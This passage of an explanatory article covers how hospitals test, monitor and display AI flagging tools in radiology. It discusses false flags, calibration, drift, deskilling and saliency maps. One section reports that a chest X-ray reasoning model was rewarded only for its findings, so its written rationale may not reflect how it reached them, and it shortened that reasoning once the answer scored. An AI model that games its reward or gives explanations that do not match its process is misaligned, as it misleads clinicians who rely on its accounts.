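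Local testers can also sort the false flags by cause and give readers the list. Brady and colleagues complain that weaker evidence from developers often consists of a single accuracy figure and a selection of the tool's best diagnoses, and omits the conditions in which the tool fails. They recommend estimating, for each type of error, how often it occurs, how likely someone is to notice it, whether that person will correct it, and what happens to the patient if it isn't corrected. A box drawn around a blood vessel by mistake may be common but easy to recognise, while a missed nodule may be much rarer but more harmful.

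The list should include scans that the software cannot process. Blum and colleagues excluded 485 mammograms because of technical problems or incomplete images, and another 4,256 from a site whose machine was incompatible with the tool for most of the study. In daily use, a scan the tool has not analysed can look the same as one it found normal, since neither has a box. Readers need a visible warning when the analysis has failed.

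### When the model learns the wrong thing

Some failures go unnoticed until someone guesses what to look for. In shortcut learning, a network learns to rely on something that accompanies the disease in its training images instead of on the disease itself. The models that detected collapsed lungs from the presence of chest drains are a well-documented case. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who co-wrote the societies' advice, studied this problem with colleagues in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). They used a large public collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain.

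The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to an X-ray with a collapsed lung than to one without. Guessing would achieve 50%. The model achieved 87% overall, but 94% for collapsed lungs with a drain and 77% for those without.

A test exposed the extent of this failure. A radiologist who knew how doctors treat collapsed lungs labelled the images that showed drains, and the researchers compared the model's results on images with and without them. An explanation of the model's output, such as a saliency map that highlighted the drain, might have raised the suspicion earlier, but it could not have shown how much accuracy the model lost when there was no drain. The ordinary test had missed the problem because its images came from the same collection as the training images and showed the same drains. A hospital could repeat the mistake if it tested the tool on scans in its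 own archive from patients who had already been treated.

### How much one flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 8 of them have cancer. The tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It then flags

0.90 × 8 = 7.2 people with cancer and 0.10 × 992 = 99.2 healthy people.

The positive predictive value is 7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 99.2) = 0.068, so only about one flag in 15 is correct. The tool misses 0.8 cancers per 1,000 people.

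These numbers are close to what happens in practice. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of a commercial tool on 117,709 past Norwegian screening examinations. These included 937 cancers, or 8 per 1,000 examinations, counting those that came to light within two years. The newer version gave its highest score to 12,605 examinations, of which 778, or one in 16, involved cancer.

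At a stricter operating point, each flag is more likely to be correct, but the tool misses more cancers. The middle column below shows the example just given, and the other two use invented but plausible figures for the same 1,000 people.

| | Looser | Original | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Cancers flagged | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Cancers missed | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
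| Healthy people flagged | 198 | 99 | 30 |
| Flags that are right | 1 in 27 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 6 |

If each flagged person takes a minute to review, the stricter setting reduces the work from about 106 minutes to 36. It also misses 1.2 more cancers, or one for every 58 false flags avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after a flag. If a reader can dismiss a false flag in ten seconds, 58 of them take about ten minutes, and most people would accept that to find another cancer. If every flag leads to a recall, 58 healthy women have to come back for tests. A hospital can therefore use a looser setting when a competent reader checks each flag and can recognise the real cancer among the false flags.

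A test set with many cancers understates how many false recalls a lower cut-off would cause for each extra cancer found where cancer is rarer. When Taib and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 10 to 4.5, the tool recalled 11 more breasts with cancer and about 73 more without, or roughly seven false recalls for each extra cancer. But more than a quarter of the breasts in their test had cancer. At 8 cancers per 1,000, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would mean nearly 300 false recalls for each extra cancer. The true figure would probably differ because the test cases were deliberately difficult.

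Researchers often choose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, known as the Youden index method. Blum and colleagues did so for the Swiss machines. This method gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. Among 1,000 people of whom 8 have cancer, one missed cancer therefore counts as much as 124 false flags. Some clinics might agree with that ratio, but they should choose it deliberately, together with the people who will review the flags and someone who can speak for the patients.

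An average predictive value also mixes obvious cancers with flags that a reader would doubt. Han, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, looked at such doubtful cases among 194 women at a Korean clinic, all of whom had a biopsy or surgery. In 16 cases, the radiologist had rated the lesion in the lowest category of suspicion that normally leads to a biopsy, while the tool had scored it 35 or more out of 100. Seven of the 16 were malignant. A reader needs this kind of figure when a flag seems unconvincing, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The figure is also of little use for flags where the reader sees nothing, since these women all had a lesion that the radiologist considered suspicious.

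### Drift and software upgrades

Even a careful local test measures only how one version of the software performs on certain scanners and with the patients of a certain period. Performance can change when any of these change, which engineers call drift. Brady and colleagues tell hospitals to expect drift, to re-evaluate every tool at least once a year, and to repeat the local test after relevant changes to the software or equipment. Such changes are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems, which is most of those in the UK's breast screening programme. It found that software versions changed over time, and that image-processing software, settings and radiation doses varied between systems. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI tools.

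An upgrade can improve a tool's average performance but worsen its results on some cases. Larsen and colleagues found that the newer version of the Norwegian tool gave its highest score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers detected by screening, up from 87.1%. Fifty-eight of these cancers gained the highest score and 11 lost it, including three that both radiologists had rated as at least moderately suspicious. Among the 200 interval cancers, the number with the highest score fell only from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers had gained that score and 24 had lost it. The new version also gave the highest score to 963 of the women whom the radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774. Radiologists used to the old version would have had to relearn some of how the tool scores mammograms.

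A hospital can keep a fixed set of difficult past cases and test every new version of the tool on them before switching over. Because the images stay the same, any change in the results must come from the software. This check can't detect changes in the scanners or the patients, so the hospital should also track the share of examinations that the tool flags each month, separately for each scanner. Brady and colleagues give the example of a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain that gets worse on only one CT scanner, after an upgrade to that scanner's software. The hospital could miss this problem if it looked only at the combined figures for all its scanners.

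Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. Brady and colleagues ask for a written plan covering whom to notify and how the department will work while it looks for the cause. Switching off a tool that only adds marks for a week may be a nuisance, but if the tool has replaced a human reader, the department needs enough staff to take the work back.

### Reviewing disagreements

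Flag rates can show that something has changed, but not whether the flags are right. Hospitals can use disagreements between the tool and its readers to check that. In a discussion of rejected findings at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, Hugh Harvey, a radiologist at Hardian Health, estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports (Carey, 2026, in *ECR*). Harvey presented no data for this, and said that many of the discrepancies are harmless but that hospitals should still collect all of them. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a discrepancy. In about half of the 650 chest scans in the American study, the radiologists' reports and the nodule tool differed over a potentially important nodule.

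Harvey advised looking at trends instead of single cases. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the tool, the tool probably has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may lie with that radiologist. This is a sensible first test, but it doesn't settle who is right, because that radiologist may read scans from the most complicated patients or be the only one who still checks each flag properly. A radiologist who almost never disagrees with the tool deserves attention too, especially if most of its flags are false, because near-perfect agreement suggests automation bias. Comparing disagreement rates by scanner helps to separate the explanations. If all the radiologists reject far more flags on images from one scanner, the cause is more likely to be the scanner than the radiologists.

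To collect this information, hospitals need a way to record a disagreement without interrupting the work. Harvey pointed out that a busy radiologist will not search through documentation for an email address to report one case. At the same session, the consultant Sergey Morozov described a pilot project by Peter Mildenberger that would let radiologists reject a wrong AI finding inside the software they use to view images. Morozov added that "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected". Without that person, a hospital could not tell the tool's errors from the readers'. Some in the audience worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them legally, which may discourage people from recording one.

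A reject button also records only incorrect flags. When the tool misses a lesion, there is no flag to reject, so the viewing software should let readers report a missed finding just as easily.

Automatic comparison can catch some of the cases where people forget to press a button. In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler described using language models to extract the findings from radiologists' reports and compare them with the imaging tool's output. Radiologists then check a sample of both the agreements and the disagreements. Kottler works for a company that develops radiology AI, but the method does not depend on the company's products.

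The sample has to include agreements because the tool and the radiologist can both be wrong. Suppose they agree on 9,200 of 10,000 scans and disagree on 800, and a reviewer checks 100 from each group. If the tool was right in 30 of the 100 disagreements, it was probably right in about 240 of the 800. If both had missed something in just one of the 100 agreements, the best estimate is 92 such misses among the 9,200. But one case in 100 is weak evidence, and the true number could be from a few to about 500. The agreements therefore need a larger sample, even though their error rate is low. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't know what the tool or the first radiologist concluded.

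### Whether readers keep their own skills

All these comparisons use the radiologist's judgement to check the tool, which works only as long as that judgement stays good. The best-known evidence that it might not comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can draw boxes around possible polyps on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

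Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, also below the starting level. They suspect that doctors who get used to the boxes become less motivated and less focused when they have to search alone.

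Other causes are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers it likely that some differences between the groups remained. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The largest drops came at the centres with the highest starting rates, where some decline would be likely by chance alone. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

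Three of the researchers later described their work as "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after using AI differed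 significantly from its rate before.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so there could be a real effect that wears off once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest decline, and the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which may have offset any loss. Neither study involved radiologists, who search still images and can go back to them. The studies are a good reason to measure how well readers perform without AI, but they aren't enough to assume that this skill will decline.

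van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose auditing performance with and without AI as two separate measures and scheduling regular practice with the software off. British breast screening already has a suitable instrument in its quality-assurance test sets, which readers could continue to complete without AI. Each set of 60 cases contains only about 32 breasts with cancer, so one poor result may be bad luck, but a decline over several sets, or across a whole department, would be harder to dismiss.

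## Choosing what to show beside a flag

Two hospitals with the same detector might display its flags differently, one showing readers only a warning that the scan looks abnormal and the other adding a box, a percentage and a paragraph of text. Researchers have compared such displays by asking readers what they want, measuring how much they trust the tool, and counting their errors. These measures often give conflicting results. The errors readers make when the tool is wrong matter most for patients, and researchers can count them only if their test includes cases the tool gets wrong.

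### What readers ask for

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees, and 42 of the 46 called explainability necessary for trusting a model. Among the senior radiologists, 79% said that features including saliency maps would make a model explainable, as did 65% of the trainees. But most of the group also said they could use a model without explanations in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists.

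People who have just looked at examples can be less enthusiastic about saliency maps. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed chest X-rays with AI diagnoses to 33 people, about five of them medical students and only about four specialising in radiology. The participants rated eight kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. For understandability, the saliency map scored 2.73, lower than a diagnosis with no explanation (3.24). A box scored 3.67, and a box with a written report scored highest, at 4.18.

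Wagner and Schlippe also tested what happened when the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Across all the formats, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the popular combination of box and report, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Each format was tested with only one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis, so a format may have done badly because its X-rays were difficult. The results are therefore a poor guide to which format is safest, but they show that people can like an explanation and still be misled by it.

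### Bare alerts and boxes

A bare alert appears when the score for the whole image passes the operating point. It is faithful to the model in a trivial sense, because it only reports the model's output. But it gives the reader nothing specific to check, so the reader has to search the whole image again and may settle on a harmless oddity as the reason for the alert.

A box narrows the search, but it isn't always the region the network scored. In a detector like the lung nodule networks described earlier, the box is part of the output. Other tools classify the whole image and then add a box, for example by drawing it around the brightest part of a saliency map. A box drawn this way has the same faults as the map. The two kinds look identical on screen, so a hospital has to ask the manufacturer which kind it is buying.

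*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) compared alerts alone with alerts accompanied by boxes. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the first session, the radiologists worked alone. In the other three, they saw the word "normal" or "abnormal" on each image and believed that it came from a different AI product each time. A member of the research team had actually chosen the results, which were the same in all three sessions and wrong for 12 patients, four with cancer and eight without.

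The researchers also told the radiologists in two sessions that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in one session that they would not. Only the final session included boxes. The table gives the error rates for the 12 patients with wrong AI results. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis left out one who had guessed that the study was about radiologists' behaviour.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | Needless CT scans when the AI result was "abnormal" |
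|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| No box, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| No box, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Box, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results clearly led these radiologists into errors they had avoided when working alone. The benefit of the box is less certain. Among the sessions with results kept on file, the radiologists missed fewer cancers when the software drew boxes, a statistically significant difference. But none of these missed cancers had a box, because the software had labelled the images "normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images saved effort, which left the radiologists with more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the result, since the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time. The difference was also only two or three readings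 out of 20 per session, because just five radiologists read four cancers each.

Keeping the result on file seemed to make the radiologists more willing to go along with a false "abnormal" (86.0% against 80.5%, also statistically significant). The difference is again about two readings out of 40. Doctors may hesitate to contradict a machine when the disagreement will be on record, and the effect could be stronger in practice, where they might have to defend the decision in court. Deleting the results would have a serious drawback, though, because hospitals need them to find out where the tool goes wrong.

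### How software computes a saliency map

The simplest saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score from 0.700 to 0.702, the pixel's gradient is 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2. The software works backwards through the network's calculations, using the chain rule from calculus, to get the gradients of all the pixels in a single pass. It then colours the pixels with the largest gradients most strongly.

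These maps tend to look speckled, so many tools use a method called Grad-CAM, which works with larger areas. Near its final layer, a typical image network holds a set of coarse grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a certain learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score would change with each value in a feature map and averages the results, which gives that feature map a weight. It then adds the weighted feature maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

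saliency = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the strength of the first pattern in a given grid cell, and w₁ is that pattern's weight. If two patterns have strengths of 4 and 2 in a cell, and weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the cell's value is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. The software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Stretching the map over the X-ray makes it look more precise than it is. Many chest X-ray networks shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels and end with a grid of seven by seven cells. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell is five centimetres wide. A smooth red patch over a seven-millimetre nodule may therefore mean only that something in that part of the lung raised the score.

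Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes, which can differ from the effect of removing a whole lesion. If the score is already close to its maximum, even decisive pixels can have gradients near zero. Other methods avoid this problem by covering one patch of the image at a time, running the network again and recording how far the score falls. This is closer to what people usually mean by "because of this patch". But an X-ray with a grey square on it is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall for that reason instead.

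### Tests of the maps, and tests with readers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. The test replaced a trained network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that reflected its learning should have changed completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but two other popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same pictures as before. These two methods were mostly tracing edges in the image, and viewers had mistaken the outlines for evidence of what the network had learned.

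Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) then ran similar tests on medical images. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, they tried eight methods on chest X-rays with pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They checked whether each map found the abnormality, changed when they scrambled the network, and stayed similar when they retrained the network or used a different design. Every method failed at least one test. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), compared seven methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists, especially on small findings.

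A faithful map can score poorly on a localisation test. If a network detects collapsed lungs from the presence of chest drains, a faithful map will highlight the drain and miss the collapsed lung, so it will fail the test because it shows the network's fault.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) showed that uninformative, noise-like maps can easily pass the scrambling test. It also showed that a network scrambled from the output end still passes on some of its original signals, so even a faithful map need not change completely. Ketabi and colleagues recommend a more direct check, which is to alter the feature that the map highlights and see whether the model's performance changes. They consider methods like Grad-CAM "not highly reliable" and think that explanations built into a network during training could be more valid, but say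 it is still unclear how well those reveal the model's decisions.

The experiments with readers give little reason to show a saliency map beside each flag. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested Grad-CAM maps from a working network. Their 94 participants (40 qualified radiographers and 54 students) judged plain X-rays of hands, wrists and arms, then saw the maps, and then saw the tool's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. On X-rays with an abnormality, average accuracy across the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the maps, and rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. The tool was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and over 40% of the participants viewed the images on a phone, so maps from a better tool, seen on a proper screen, might not have lowered accuracy.

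The participants noticed that something was wrong, and their trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 during the study. But this general loss of trust didn't protect them from the tool's specific errors. When the tool was wrong, their accuracy dropped from about 62% before they saw any AI output to about 58% after they had seen all of it.

Radiologists can also value a map that barely changes their accuracy. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked four radiologists to class 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. The maps came from the patch-covering method. Accuracy was 75.0% without AI and 75.3% with the map alone, and 55% of the changes radiologists made because of the map alone were wrong. Three of the four still called the map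 useful for checking the algorithm's quality.

The radiologists' accuracy reached 77.8% after they had also seen the tool's classification and its certainty. That was better than either the radiologists or the tool did alone (the tool was right about 73% of the time), but the gain was only five or six lesions in 200.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help when the tool is wrong. In two experiments, 92 radiologists rated how suspicious each breast looked on 15 mammograms. They were right 78% of the time when the AI suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Some saw only the suggestion, some could also open a saliency map, and some could open the map and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. Error rates did not differ significantly between these groups. Showing other participants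 a video about the pitfalls of AI made no significant difference either.

A senior radiologist drew these maps by hand, so the experiment tested plausible-looking maps rather than maps that accurately showed what a network had used. It also split the 92 participants among seven groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants opened the feature chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so it had little chance to help.

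A saliency map may not accurately reflect how the model produced an individual flag, and it has not been shown to protect against wrong output. Saliency maps are more useful to developers looking for shortcuts the model has learned.

### Confidence scores

A network's final output is usually a number between 0 and 1, which many tools display as a percentage. This percentage faithfully reports what the model computed, but it may be a bad estimate of how likely the flag is to be right. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, the tool classed one X-ray with an abnormality as normal and showed 99.3% confidence.

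A calibrated score matches how often the tool turns out to be right. Suppose a hospital follows up 1,000 flags and gets these results:

| Score shown | Flags | Correct flags expected | Correct flags found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 90 |
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 30 |

Flags with higher scores are more often correct, but all the scores are too high. The hospital could fix this without changing the network by displaying 60%, 30% and 5% instead. It would need to check the new figures on later cases, because when 60 out of 100 flags are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

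Calibration does not carry over to a group of patients in which the disease is more or less common. Suppose a score of 80% is calibrated in a test set where half of the women have cancer. Among women with that score, four have cancer for every one who doesn't. In a screening programme where 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, there are 124 healthy women for each woman with cancer, instead of one. If the tool responds to the images in the same way, four women with a score of 80% will have cancer for every 124 who don't. Their chance of cancer is 4 ÷ 128, or about 3%.

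A display that uses words such as "malignant, high confidence" should also give the probability of malignancy, which can be surprisingly low. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, 2024) describes a Dutch study of a lung nodule tool whose output the researchers had adjusted for how common cancer was. When the tool classed a nodule as malignant, the chance that it was malignant was 38% if the tool's confidence was high and 25% if it was low. A radiologist who saw only the words "malignant, high confidence" would probably have guessed much more than 38%.

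Even well-calibrated scores may not help the reader choose between flags. If one flag in ten is correct and the tool gives every flag a score of 10%, the scores are perfectly calibrated but identical. A middling score may also mean either that the tool learned from many similar lesions, half of which were cancers, or that the image is unlike anything in its training data. A common way to tell these apart is to train several networks separately and compare their scores for the image. If the scores are far apart, the average deserves little weight.

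Some researchers now display this second kind of uncertainty. A team that included the breast radiologist Manisha Bahl presented one such system at the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) meeting that ended on 3 December 2026. It sorts AI results for mammograms into three zones. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that the first zone is for reliable positive results, the second is for reliable negative results, and the third is for results where radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones (93% in the article's summary). Specificity and positive predictive value did not differ significantly.

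This is a large gain in sensitivity, but the test was very different from ordinary screening. Without AI, only 66.4% of the readers' negative results were correct, so about a third of the women they cleared had cancer. In a real screening programme, nearly all negative results are correct because nearly everyone is healthy. The test set must therefore have contained a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, and the zones may need new boundaries for use in screening. Bahl called for larger reader studies and validation in diverse screening populations.

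The idea is promising because it shows readers when to ignore the tool, which neither a box nor a saliency map does. Its value depends on how many examinations fall into the uncertain zone and whether most of the tool's errors fall there too. An error in a "reliable" zone could do more harm than an ordinary one, because the display gives the reader less reason to question it.

### Similar past cases

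Radiologists often compare a puzzling image with earlier ones. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 33 of the 46 participants said similar cases helped them sometimes or most of the time. Software can find such cases by comparing the features a network computes for the new image with those of stored images, and can then show the closest matches.

How faithfully a matching example explains a flag depends on the network. Some networks classify an image by measuring its similarity to a set of stored examples, called prototypes, so showing the prototype reveals part of how the network reached its result. If a separate search finds the match after the network has produced its result, the match shows only that the network computed similar features for both images. Those features might reflect the scanner or the patient's build rather than the disease.

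Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, computer scientists at Johns Hopkins University, led an experiment that compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice. As RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant, and the advice was wrong for two of the eight. Some physicians saw a box around the important area, and others saw a typical example of the disease that the assistant had diagnosed. The researchers called the box a local explanation and the example a global explanation, though "global explanation" usually means a description of how a model works in general.

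| AI advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with an example case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, the box helped more than the example. One X-ray showed a broken rib, which is easy to overlook. With correct advice, 64% of the physicians who saw a box diagnosed the fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw an example, which shows what a broken rib looks like but not which rib to check.

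When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either display, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw a box also agreed with the assistant more quickly, whether or not it was right. No group read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors the advice caused. It also didn't test how well software would choose the boxes and examples, because radiologists had prepared both.

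A single typical example is also weak evidence. If the tool wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and then displays a textbook case, the two images will almost certainly look somewhat alike. A better display would show the few most similar cases, whatever their diagnosis, with the biopsy or follow-up result for each. If three of the five spots most like the flagged one turned out to be blood vessels, the reader would have a reason to doubt the flag.

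### Listed features and written rationales

Tools can also describe a finding in words, most simply as a short list of features such as a nodule's diameter, density, margin and location. A reader can check each feature on the image. However, the features may not explain the tool's output, because the software may measure them separately from the network that computes the score.

The Dutch study tested such a list. Twenty radiologists from seven medical centres each assessed seven CT scans, first alone and then with the tool's output. All saw the marked nodules, the classification and its confidence. Half also saw the list of features, which they believed came from the AI, although two expert radiologists had written it. Across the 140 assessments, the radiologists changed the number of nodules 27 times, the estimated chance of cancer 32 times and the follow-up advice 12 times. In 82 assessments,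 they also changed how confident they were in the nodules they had found, mostly upwards. Neither the number of changes nor the radiologists' confidence differed significantly between those who saw the list and those who didn't.

Trust fell significantly among the radiologists who saw the features, and Ewals suggests that explanations can damage trust when they don't consistently support the estimated chance of cancer. It is reasonable to lose trust when a smooth, harmless-looking nodule gets a high score. But people had written the features and a network had computed the scores, so radiologists could not learn how the network worked from the mismatch.

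Before starting, every radiologist also completed one of two tutorials on the tool's abilities and common mistakes. Both used three example scans, which included false marks and missed nodules, and one added four questions with feedback. Both tutorials improved the radiologists' understanding of the tool, and which one they took made no significant difference to how they used its output. A hospital can therefore teach radiologists about typical failures in advance and keep that information off the screen, although better understanding doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

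Newer models write whole paragraphs. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model that goes through an X-ray region by region and then lists its findings. Radiologists recorded themselves thinking aloud about 100 X-rays, and a language model then rewrote about 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style. The researchers trained the X-ray model on the rewritten reports, then rewarded it for correct findings.

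The reward depends on the overlap between the model's list of findings and the correct list. If the patient has an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung, and the model lists both plus a fracture the patient doesn't have, it gets two out of three, or 0.67. It gets nothing for the findings if the answer is in the wrong format, and it loses points if the whole text is too short. No part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning is true, so the model would still get 0.67 if its reasoning put the fluid on the wrong side of the chest.

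Two details of the training suggest that the model's written reasoning may not reliably show how it reaches its findings. Without the penalty for short answers, the model quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once its list of findings was correct, so it apparently didn't need most of the text to produce the list. The rewritten reports also contained observations that nobody had recorded. In the published example, the original report doesn't mention the windpipe or the ribs, but the rewritten version describes both as normal. A model trained on such texts learns to write "the ribs appear normal" as a matter of style.

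Myronenko and colleagues tested the model with two radiologists and ten cases. With the full reasoning and a draft report, the average time for an abnormal case fell from about five and a half minutes to two and a half. But the radiologists had already read each case twice by then, and the draft report alone would have saved typing. They rated the reasoning highly and said they would look again if it disagreed with them. The study did not measure whether the text led them to accept wrong findings.

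Readers can check a written rationale by looking at the place in the image where it describes fluid. But the most useful rationales ran to 600 or 700 tokens (words or parts of words), which takes about two minutes to read. A reader in a hurry will probably skim it and come away mainly with the impression that someone has examined the image carefully.

### A minimum display for a detection flag

For a tool that only marks possible abnormalities, a useful display can be small:

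- a box or outline close around the finding, which the reader can hide with one key to see the image underneath
- the type of finding, such as "possible nodule", instead of just "abnormal"
- how often flags of this type and score have proved correct on local patients, if the hospital has followed up enough of them to know
- a line confirming that the analysis finished and naming what the tool looks for, so that nobody mistakes a failed analysis or an untested disease for a normal result

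Readers' training should cover the tool's usual false alarms and the types of patients it was never tested on, and the same information should be available through a link. If the hospital hasn't checked the tool's calibration, showing no percentage is safer than showing the network's raw score. A saliency map or a long rationale should stay off the screen unless a test that included wrong flags has shown that it reduces readers' errors.

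If the tool performed as the Dutch detector did, the radiologist in the emergency department would then see a box around the seven-millimetre spot and the words "possible nodule; about 1 in 18 marks like this needs follow-up". This is enough to prompt a careful look without suggesting that the spot is probably cancer. The low figure might lead some readers to dismiss flags too quickly, and none of these experiments tested that wording. A hospital could test it by giving its readers old scans with both right and wrong flags, showing the figure with half of them and the box alone with the rest, and counting how often readers dismiss right flags and accept wrong ones.

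## Placing the radiologist's reading before, beside or after the AI's

In the emergency department, the radiologist had already judged the chest scan normal when the AI drew a box around the seven-millimetre spot. If the box had been there from the start, the radiologist might have accepted it more readily, or searched the rest of the lungs less carefully. A hospital that buys a flagging tool therefore also has to decide whether radiologists see its output before, during or after their own reading.

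### Seven ways to arrange the reading

When the radiologist reads first, they examine the whole image and form an opinion, then switch on the AI's flags and decide whether to revise that opinion. When the radiologist reads with the AI, the flags are visible from the start, which adds little time. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a test in which radiologists took 146 seconds per case alone and 149 with AI. Their sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% with AI, and their specificity from 77% to 79%.

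When the AI reads first, its marks count as a reading, and a human then confirms them, rejects them or adds others. In a programme with double reading, this saves one of the two human readings. Using the AI as an independent second reader also saves one, but neither the human nor the AI has access to the other's opinion, and a further human reading settles disagreements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of this arrangement in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). Replacing one radiologist with AI also increased arbitration by 38%, according to Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

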